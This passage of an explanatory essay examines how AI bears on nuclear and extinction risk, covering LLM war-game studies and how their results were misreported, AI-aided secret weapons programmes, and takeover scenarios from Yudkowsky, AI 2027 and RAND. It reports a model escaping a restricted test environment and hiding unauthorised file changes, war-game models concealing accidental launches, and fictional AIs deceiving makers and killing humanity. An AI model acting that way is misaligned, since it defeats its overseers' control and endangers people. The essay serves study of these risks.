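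The scarcity of bomb material also doesn't prevent sabotage, because someone can damage a nuclear power station to release radiation without having any. The Frontier Model Forum lists sabotage and theft as the most serious dangers. Someone planning either crime might ask a chatbot questions about buildings, software or staff that look the same as questions about any other industrial site, so a filter trained to recognise talk of nuclear weapons could easily miss them.

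Hacking ability may therefore matter more to nuclear security than knowledge of physics. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) begins with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. The day after Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 experts began a meeting at Asilomar in California on how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons. Herzog and colleagues report that AI will affect the two differently. They add that several AI companies had introduced restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. They don't report a similar finding for nuclear weapons.

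### Help for a state's weapons programme

The argument that bomb material is scarce is much less reassuring about states. A terrorist group would have to steal or buy uranium or plutonium, but a state can build the plants to make its own. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the first built its bombs in the 1940s, before AI systems existed. States therefore don't need AI to build a bomb, but it might still help a government that wanted to work faster or with fewer experts.

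Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that wealthy states with skilled scientists had the most to gain from AI in weapons development generally. For nuclear weapons, they thought AI would be of limited use to advanced nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. The state that would benefit most is therefore probably one with a capable nuclear industry but no bomb. It would be more likely to train its own model on its own data than to ask Claude, so Anthropic's filter would hardly affect it. It might still struggle to use AI well, because bureaucracies are slow and AI specialists rarely work in the same teams as nuclear engineers.

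The main difficulty for a state building a bomb is often avoiding discovery. Making uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large facilities or gives off traces that inspectors can detect, so monitoring has concentrated on this stage. Even so, inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. Turning the material into a weapon is harder to observe, because scientists can do it in small or scattered laboratories.

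Allison and Herzog think AI could make secret programmes easier to hide. A state might need to recruit fewer experts, and AI combined with 3D printing might help it make parts it would otherwise have to import. AI could also help detect these programmes by searching satellite images and trade records. Allison and Herzog worry that the tools for hiding programmes will improve faster, because commercial demand drives them, while governments tend to improve monitoring only after a crisis.

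Their mathematical model represents this with two scores. The ability to hide a programme starts at 20 and the ability to detect one at 50. The hiding score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a limit of 120, while the detection score jumps to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven. The chance of catching a programme falls as the gap closes. They assume that some state starts a secret programme about once every twenty years. In a second version, states try up to four times as often once hiding has become much easier than detection.

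| Time for the tools for hiding to double in ability, at first | Chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years | Same, if states try more often when detection is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% |

Allison and Herzog describe the index behind these percentages as a way to structure the analysis, and the percentages are not forecasts. The results depend largely on the scores they chose. They set the limit for hiding at about twice the highest score that detection reaches, so hiding overtakes detection in every row of the table, after a little more than six years in the slowest case. A reader who thinks a uranium enrichment plant will always be hard to conceal could lower that limit and get a much smaller risk.

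The model is more useful for comparing responses. Allison and Herzog also tried a version with three much larger improvements in detection, starting in the first year. The risk almost disappeared in the case where AI improved most slowly, but it barely changed in the fastest case, with states trying to get a bomb at a constant rate. They conclude that if AI improves that quickly, better monitoring won't be enough, and governments would do more good by restricting the technology or reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

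## Could AI help start a nuclear war, and how have war-game results been reported?

People commonly imagine AI starting a nuclear war by seizing the missiles. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into an American military computer, the WOPR, and starts an apparent game that nearly leads to a real war. Writers on the subject often refer to these films. Tangermann, in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, called one set of experimental results "Skynet-level aggressive". Specialists make such references too, though more wryly, as when Panda and Reddie (2026) ask in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, "Who doesn't love a little Skynet fear with their morning coffee?"

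Most specialists worry that people will order a war, with AI influencing what they believe and how fast they act. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*. The danger is similar for much of the film *WarGames*, in which officers may mistake a simulated Soviet attack on their screens for a real one and retaliate. Something like this had happened in 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and looked like a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors, which showed no attack.

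### How AI could lead to a launch

A country that detects incoming missiles can fire its own before they land. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the country's leader would have only minutes to decide. An AI system that combined data from satellites and radars could wrongly report an attack. The false report could start a war only if officers passed it on as credible, no other sensors contradicted it, and the leader fired without waiting for an explosion. The other country would then detect a real attack and probably answer it.

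Training AI to detect a nuclear missile attack would be hard because no country has ever launched one, so engineers would have to use simulated attacks. Real attacks are also so rare that most alarms would probably be false, as with Anthropic's nuclear filter. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to start with so few. An AI system trained to spot missiles might not take that into account. But the false alarm was caused by sunlight on clouds, which better software might have recognized, so AI could also prevent false alarms.

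Even if it made no mistakes, AI could also shorten the time for a decision. If one country's AI lets it plan and order strikes faster, its rival may fear that it couldn't respond in time. The rival might buy similar tools, let lower-ranking commanders launch weapons, or plan to fire at the first sign of an attack. Both sides would then have less time to check a warning or call each other. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers spent about 43 hours in recorded meetings. Many of them favoured air strikes at first, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. With only ten minutes to decide, the government might have gone with its first idea.

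A leader can keep full control of nuclear weapons and still trust a machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. An AI system might summarise the intelligence, predict that the enemy is about to attack and rank the possible responses. If the leader's advisers have no time to check its reasoning, the leader may choose the top-ranked option. Governments' pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches wouldn't prevent this, because a human would still give the order. Tong Zhao, a nuclear specialist at Princeton University, thinks a very fast crisis would give military planners "stronger incentives to rely on AI", Common Dreams reported. Zhao also says it is uncertain how far the major powers use AI advice in real military decisions.

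Another danger is the fear that an enemy's AI could find hidden weapons. A nuclear-armed country can wait in a crisis if it is confident that some of its submarines or mobile missiles would survive an attack. If it thinks the enemy can find and destroy them all, it may be tempted to fire them first. Before that, it might move missiles out of their bases or authorise commanders to launch without further orders, and the enemy could mistake these precautions for preparations to attack. These dangers exist even if the enemy's AI doesn't work, as long as the other side believes it does. However, to be safe from retaliation, an attacker would have to find nearly all the hidden weapons at the same moment, which is much harder than finding one submarine.

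Much about military AI is secret, so the public evidence comes mostly from war games in which language models play national leaders. These games are most relevant to the worry that AI will give leaders bad advice, because they show what a model might recommend. They don't test whether AI would misread a radar signal or be able to find a submarine.

### Payne's war games

*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported an influential early experiment in which a group that included Stanford University researchers tested five language models. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, later told Politico that "it's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", and that nobody really knew why. The models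 tested are now long out of date.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more elaborate game with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

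Two of the seven scenarios were clashes between a rising power and a declining one. The others were a dispute that allies were watching as a test of resolve, a race for rare minerals, a standoff over a vital territory, a threat to overthrow the government, and a crisis in which each side had reason to fear a nuclear first strike. Four scenarios had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, while games in the other three could last up to 40.

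On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a "ladder" of 30 options, which Payne adapted from the work of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn:

- eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender;
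- a return to the positions held before the crisis;
- eleven non-nuclear moves, from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war;
- ten nuclear moves, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to destroying the enemy's capital and other cities.

Payne distinguishes tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, from strategic nuclear war, meaning an attack on the enemy's population. At least one side reached the tactical level in nearly every game, but only three games ended in strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, in the first-strike scenario. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the game replaced its nuclear moves with more extreme ones. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

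The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but none ever chose any of the eight concessions, which included proposing a ceasefire. Their mildest move was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of all moves.

The deadlines seemed to matter most for GPT-5.2. In games without one, it reached the tactical level once in six attempts and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight. On the last turn of the race for minerals, its stated reason for a nuclear strike was that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may behave very differently in another. But the scenarios also differed, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of time pressure.

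The models' handling of accidents received much less attention. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, and the game notified only the player whose move it had changed. The instructions prompted that player to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever disclosed an accident, and opponents treated them as deliberate aggression. In a real crisis, a government that concealed an accidental launch would lose one of its best chances to stop the war.

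### What happened in 95 per cent of the games

Many news reports said that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), had a milder headline, and its opening sentence described models "threatening nuclear strikes". A reader who compared the two might conclude that journalists had reported threats as actual strikes.

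Payne's paper contains two separate counts of 20 out of 21 games, or 95 per cent. The first is of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes threats and preparations. The second is of games in which at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical use. The university's headline refers to signalling and the news reports refer to use, although further down the university's page Payne says that "95% of games saw tactical nuclear use".

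| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | At least one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Tactical use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Strategic threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% | 14% |

In the middle rows, the last column is higher than the figures for individual models because it counts a game if either side reaches the level. This is why the university could report, on the same page, that tactical use was "less common" than threats and that it happened in 95 per cent of games. Each model used nuclear weapons less often than it threatened to, but in almost every game at least one of the two players used them.

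Even the count of tactical use may be slightly too high. Payne gave each option a hidden number and counted everything from 450 upwards as use, but two of the options above 450 are threats: targeting major cities while demanding surrender (850), and preparing a strategic strike as a last warning (950). In one game, Claude said it chose a strategic threat because this stayed "below actual nuclear use". Payne notes three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these came from three different games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the true figure would still be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent.

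The 95 per cent figure also doesn't show how often the models chose nuclear strikes within a game, because a game with one strike in forty turns counts the same as a game with ten. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose options at or above the tactical level in at most 11 per cent of its moves. This is hard to guess from New Scientist's headline, which Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations* repeated.

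Some reports made plainer mistakes. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put tactical use at about 75 per cent of games, which is close to the average of the three models' separate rates. It also said that no model had voluntarily chosen all-out nuclear war, though Gemini had. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* made the opposite error, saying in its headline that the chatbots had launched strategic strikes three times without mentioning that some were accidental. An AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an AI-written summary, *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026). It credits the research to King's "and other institutions", though Payne is the paper's only author.

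Payne is responsible for at least one of the errors. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), an essay for general readers, Payne writes that opponents backed down only 25 per cent of the time after a model used tactical nuclear weapons. Axios repeated the figure. In the paper, the 25 per cent figure covers all nuclear moves, including mere signalling. For tactical use and above, the paper gives 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another.

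### How much the rules shaped the results

The game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive move gained territory, and the bigger the gap between the two moves, the more it gained. A side won outright if it gained enough territory, and in games with a deadline, whoever held more at the end won. A player that made a concession lost territory and got nothing in return, so it is less surprising that no model made one. Real leaders can trade concessions, as in 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba and the United States secretly agreed to remove its own from Turkey.

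The scoring can't fully explain the models' choices, because GPT-5.2 held back in the games without deadlines even as it lost them. The instructions also pushed the players towards nuclear weapons. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told them that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". When nick238 posted *Shall we play a game?* on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a reader pointed to another line in the game's code that told the models nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake".

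The LessWrong post objects to the accidents, which could only make a move more aggressive. They affected 18 of the 21 games, and Payne included them in the models' totals. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent for strategic nuclear war in the table comes entirely from accidents, as does the only apparent evidence that it was more prone than Claude to escalate that far.

Payne anticipates the objection that the Cold War setting led the models to copy what they had read about the period. Each model played both countries and behaved much the same whichever one it led. Given identical instructions, the three models also behaved very differently from each other, which Payne takes as evidence that the setting did not determine the outcome. This is good evidence against the claim that the instructions dictated every move, but weaker evidence against the claim that they made all three models more aggressive, since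 the models could all become more aggressive and still differ greatly from each other.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) provides some evidence that a war game's rules affect how AI players behave. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and could describe any move they liked instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players began using nuclear weapons. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they don't know which of the differences between their game and Payne's mattered.

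Panda and Reddie suggest that the cause lies in the models' training data. Strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only if the enemy believes it, while officials discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore reflect a distorted picture of how leaders think. This explanation is plausible and fits Schneider's remark about de-escalation, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing a model's training data.

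Another objection is that nobody dies in a game. "I would use strategic nukes in 100% simulations, just because I can," wrote one Hacker News reader, and others recalled doing so in the computer game *Civilization*. Payne accepts that the scenarios are "deliberately artificial" and says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but is concerned that armed forces already use them for advice. A model advising a government would also receive a real crisis as text, so it might treat the crisis like a game. Zhao suspects that AI models may not understand "stakes" as humans do, so telling them that the crisis was real might change little.

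Payne's game had no human players, so it can't show that AI is more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne contrasts the models with human leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but concedes that luck may partly explain this record. Few leaders have faced a crisis as extreme as those in the game, and people playing under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons in most matches.

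The closest human comparison comes from a different game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 107 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found considerable agreement overall, but also significant differences. Payne, describing the same research, stresses that the models were more aggressive than the experts and were easily swayed by changes in the scenario.

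Payne's 21 games are too few to give reliable rates, as the paper acknowledges, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that such simulations are still useful because they can reveal ways a crisis might escalate that strategists hadn't thought of, even though they can't predict what will happen. By that standard, the findings that the models did not mention accidents and that GPT-5.2 behaved differently under a deadline are more valuable than the 95 per cent figure.

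League and Dawson propose testing whether the game's rules affect the results by running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether the players have an assigned goal and whether they choose their actions from a list. If the players stopped using nuclear weapons once they could set their own goals, Payne's figure would mostly reflect the design of the game. That would be only partly reassuring, because a government that asked an AI system for advice in a real crisis would presumably give it a goal.

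## Why do scenarios in which AI kills everyone strike many readers as science fiction?

In most accounts of how AI could start a nuclear war, people give the order to fire and much of the world survives. Readers have to accept much more in scenarios where AI kills everyone, which usually involve an AI system far more capable than any human, a reason for it to want people dead, and a weapon that leaves no survivors. Most readers have encountered these only in novels and films. Critics have argued mostly about the weapon, perhaps because scientists can check that part most easily.

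### Yudkowsky's microscopic machines

The best-known scenario comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about AI. In the scenario, a superhuman AI designs molecules, orders them online from commercial laboratories, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix them. The molecules form a tiny factory that makes microscopic machines. These copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

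Yudkowsky calls his scenario of an AI killing everyone with microscopic machines a "lower-bound model", meaning the least that a superhuman AI could do. If humans can think of a method that would work, a more capable mind should find one at least as good. The AI could therefore use a different method, but the argument still depends on microscopic machines being possible.

Yudkowsky's name for them, "diamondoid bacteria", has itself drawn criticism. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal investigated the phrase in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) and found no scientific paper that used it. Yudkowsky seems to have coined it on Twitter in 2021. Émile Torres, who criticizes the movement concerned with human extinction, called the idea "patently ridiculous". titotal warns that people who look up a technical-sounding term and find nothing will assume that its author made everything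 up.

The phrase did have real research behind it, however. In the early 2000s a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build objects atom by atom from diamond-like materials. A machine that could do this might also build copies of itself. The group hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030, but nearly all its published work was theoretical. One paper described a simulation of a very simple step, in which a tool puts two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and lets go. The better of two designs failed four times out of five. A later paper reported that it worked every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

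Only one team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried experiments, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged a diamond surface at atomic scale, so the researchers couldn't have told whether an attempt had succeeded. At the current rate of research, titotal guesses that such machines are at least sixty years away, if they are possible at all.

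A superhuman AI might work much faster. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, which surpassed human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. titotal replies that a program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, whereas an accurate simulation of a chemical reaction can take weeks. In a laboratory, people also have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time.

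This is a strong objection to Yudkowsky's claim that the AI would "not find it difficult" to build such machines, but a weaker reason to think that no AI ever could. titotal looked mainly at the next decade or so and assumed no sudden leap to superhuman AI, but Yudkowsky has such a leap in mind. Some readers also noted that an AI could spend years on the work, as long as nobody noticed.

Yudkowsky has one good precedent in AlphaFold 2, which can largely predict how proteins fold, something critics used to doubt even a superintelligence could do. But it learned from a huge collection of protein structures that scientists had already measured. Nobody has comparable data on self-copying machines, so an AI would have to collect it through the slow experiments that titotal describes.

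Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Lawfare's review, the book says little about when superhuman AI might arrive and concentrates on what would happen if it did. It claims that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The reviewer takes the possibility of such a machine seriously, and recalls that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons also once seemed unattainable though the laws of physics allowed them. That comparison supports the claim that someone could build a superhuman AI, but gives no reason to think that the AI would kill everyone.

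### The biological ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about the next few years of AI, with two endings. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the group's material "in an engaging style". In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI system despite signs that it is working against its makers. The system designs a successor to serve its own ends, and the government comes to trust the successor. By 2030 the resulting AI, Consensus-1, is covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. People are in its way, so it secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered pathogens, kills most of them within hours and sends drones after the survivors.

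Later in *AI 2027*, the AI breeds creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", which sit in offices and approve of whatever it does. Details like these make the story memorable but also make it read like a novel. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* and said that Netflix should buy the rights. By contrast, *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by staff at MIRI, calls the deadly ending the only realistic one and says that the happier ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

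The most detailed criticism of the biological attack scenario came from Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, in *My response to AI 2027*. Buterin accepts most of the story for the sake of argument, but objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now. In the story, doctors have cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that a civilisation that could do this could also clean the air in its buildings, detect unknown viruses quickly and strengthen people's immune systems.

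Buterin estimates that better air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so these measures would just about stop even measles. But Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 for the total, and at 10 measles would still spread. An AI could design something worse than measles, but a dozen pathogens would probably not reach everyone unnoticed if sensors were checking for unfamiliar genetic material.

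Buterin doesn't expect people to win such a war easily. The aim is only to make an attack likely enough to fail that an AI with a comfortable position in the world wouldn't risk it. That also requires some of the defences to stay outside Consensus-1's control, safe from its hackers, and in the hands of people it hasn't persuaded to stop worrying.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, partly agreed, saying that whatever really happens will probably be "a lot less... clean" and that the group simplified the ending to keep the story short. But in the story, all the most capable AI systems work against people. They would design the filters and sensors, and could quietly neglect any that would get in their way. Yudkowsky added in the same discussion that protective technology rarely arrives in time, and asked why nobody had built an AI that talks people out of delusions before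 chatbots began to encourage them.

Tom Davidson, another participant, thought that the company's staff might catch the AI neglecting its work. They could ask it for its fifty best ideas for defence, ask human experts for fifty more, and be suspicious if the experts had a good idea that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would agree on what an omission meant, since people can always find an innocent explanation. Davidson's test would take little effort and might work on a system only slightly more capable than the experts, but it would be much less useful against one whose best ideas no expert could have thought of.

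Buterin is therefore right that a pathogen alone would probably not kill everyone as neatly as the scenario describes. Kokotajlo's reply also holds if the rest of the scenario is true, because an AI that runs the factories can decide which defences they make. They disagree more about whether one group of hostile AI systems could get that far ahead of everyone else than about biology.

The early part of *AI 2027* now looks less fantastic than it did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. The organisation was grading its own predictions, but it also published the ones it had got wrong. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the original project,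 had found the scenario "farfetched". A year later, its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) called many of the specific predictions "scarily close to our reality".

One of those predictions was that AI would become good at hacking as a side effect of learning to write code, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers put that model in a restricted environment and told it to try to get out. It succeeded and emailed one of them. In another test, it hid unauthorised changes it had made to files, without being told to. These tests are evidence that AI systems can escape some restrictions and sometimes conceal what they have done, but only slight evidence for the ending, which requires an AI to pursue its own plan for years and control an economy run by robots.

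Marcus called the scenario a string of longshots and, using invented probabilities for eight steps, put its chance of coming true at practically zero. Marcus also pointed out that one late step would delay all the rest. That has happened, since AI Futures Project now expects the jump to superhuman AI a year or more later than in the story. But a delay is little comfort to someone worried about how the story ends, because one of the steps would have to fail altogether to prevent that ending.

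### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 the research institute RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They tried to disprove this by examining whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate, but did not consider whether it would want to.

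If an AI fired all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, it would cause a catastrophe on a scale nobody has ever seen, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild. People live in too many places for the warheads to hit everyone. Soot from burning cities would darken the sky and ruin harvests, but the team calculated that there would be less of it than the ash from the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

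The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and the team thought a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But it judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it infected. The main obstacle would be people who isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The AI would have to find and kill them too, while the engineers who ran its power stations and data centres were dying. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team cannot say whether extinction in this way is likely, but "cannot rule out the possibility".

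The most threatening of the three methods, and the one people rarely mention, was releasing industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The team calculated that a very large release, though less by weight than the plastic people make each year, could make everywhere on Earth too hot to live. An AI would have to arrange and hide production on that scale, and the report found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in doing so.

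Vermeer writes that an AI could carry out any of these plans only if it aimed at extinction, controlled the relevant machinery, deceived or persuaded people for long enough, and could keep running without them. The team thought each plan would be immensely difficult and that none could happen by accident. Vermeer still concluded that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone, and that someone might unintentionally build a system that meets all four conditions.

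Readers could easily find the report more reassuring than it is. Its hypothesis stands unless someone describes a conclusive threat, so a merely possible threat counts in the sceptics' favour. The report also examined each weapon mainly by itself. The Sociable quotes its warning that a realistic attacker might combine them, for instance by using nuclear weapons on places a disease had missed. Even if thousands of people survived, a later natural disaster might kill them.

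### An AI that has already taken control

The Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit that asks Americans to name possible causes of extinction, objected to RAND's whole approach. It said RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would use only the three methods it had examined. More importantly, conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. In May 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. In the Observatory's view, an AI could similarly take control of the world with a show of force and a lot of persuasion, and would then have unlimited time to kill everyone by any means.

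If that is right, most of the obstacles RAND describes would be easier to overcome. An AI that already ruled would not need a disease that spread everywhere before anyone noticed, since it could deal with isolated groups one at a time. It could also build robots to maintain its machines before it harmed anybody.

The reply assumes, however, that an AI could take control, which is at least as disputed as the claims about weapons. German troops had already invaded the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and thousands of officials and policemen then helped to run the occupation. An AI without an army of robots would need many people to obey it. The Dutch also surrendered because they expected most of the country to live. People who knew that the AI meant to kill them all would have little reason to surrender, so it would have to hide its purpose from almost everyone until it no longer needed them.

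The Observatory also assumes that an AI's control would last. The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany, and there would be no outside armies if one AI controlled the world. But rival AI systems, or people who still had some weapons, might be able to defeat it. An AI securely in control would also still need a reason to kill everyone. It might do so to free land for factories, as in *AI 2027*, or it might not find it worth the effort. RAND's requirement that the AI aim at extinction, or at least be willing to cause it, applies even to an AI that is already in control.

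The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. But the scenario does show that RAND's figures on warheads and death rates apply to a narrower question than whether AI could end humanity, namely how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone while people still controlled most of the world.

### Why detail and vagueness both invite disbelief

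Some warnings of human extinction give little detail about how it would happen. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026 after researchers at Anthropic had warned of extinction, states that a rogue AI could "in theory" develop biological or chemical weapons, attack infrastructure or centralise power, but doesn't describe how any of these would kill everyone. It then lists people's estimates of the chance of disaster, from Elon Musk's figure of about 20 per cent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent. Some of these people mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of society or the loss of human control. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

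A sceptic can fairly call an account like this empty, because it contains nothing to check and would read the same whether the danger was large or tiny. The start-up Mechanize made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, saying that its arguments "aren't rooted in evidence". *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reprints the company's essay with replies from a reader, who thought Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphors had made the arguments seem weaker than they are.

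Scenarios in which AI kills everyone can seem like science fiction partly because nobody would survive to confirm the prediction and learn from it. Yudkowsky holds that people will get only one attempt at controlling a superhuman AI, because a failure would kill everyone. But the prediction depends on other claims that researchers can test now, such as the claim that training gives AI systems aims their makers didn't intend. Evidence can test the prediction to the extent that its supporters say beforehand which results would make them less worried.

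Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a detailed, month-by-month scenario. They write that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and that much of the project's value would have been lost if they had merely asserted that a superhuman AI would find some way to win. Writing out each month made them notice questions they had missed, and it let other people check their predictions afterwards. But the detail also gave Buterin a specific attack to criticize and Marcus a series of unlikely events whose probabilities he could multiply.

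Readers of titotal's article disagreed about how much it matters when a critic refutes one of these details. In one reader's analogy, Alice says repeatedly that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, she says the ship will hit a sandbank instead. She may be right, but the reader thought people should now trust her a little less. Another reader replied that Alice was really claiming that a saboteur was on board. In this reader's view, the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do, so showing that they were sound did not weaken the case that there was one.

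The first reader has a slightly stronger argument. People asked for an example usually give one of their best. If ten of the best examples all fail, a saboteur must be less able to sink the ship than Alice thought, so each failure should count for something. How much it counts depends on why someone believed her. Someone convinced by the boilers should change their mind a lot, but someone who has seen the saboteur's letters should hardly change it at all. titotal was careful to tell readers that the article was "only an investigation into one specific method".

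Sceptics who say that somebody would develop a defence are being as vague as people who say that the AI would find a way to kill everyone. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival story, up to about 2035, in which the defences work. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who builds the protective AI, and when, if the hostile systems are already more capable and trying to stop anyone from building it.

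### The comparison with chess

People who find the detailed stories too easy to attack often use an analogy to chess instead. An ordinary player can be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict any of the grandmaster's moves. *AI 2027* compares writing its own later chapters to guessing the moves of a much better player. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the researcher Abram Demski argued that an AI's real method of killing people would probably be better than any humans could devise, so finding flaws in one method proves little.

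The chess comparison does show that it is a mistake to feel safe from AI only because every plan one has heard of has a flaw. A chess player can lose even if nobody can say in advance how it will happen. RAND's failure to find an easy way to kill everyone is some evidence that there isn't one, but a more capable planner might find one that three researchers did not.

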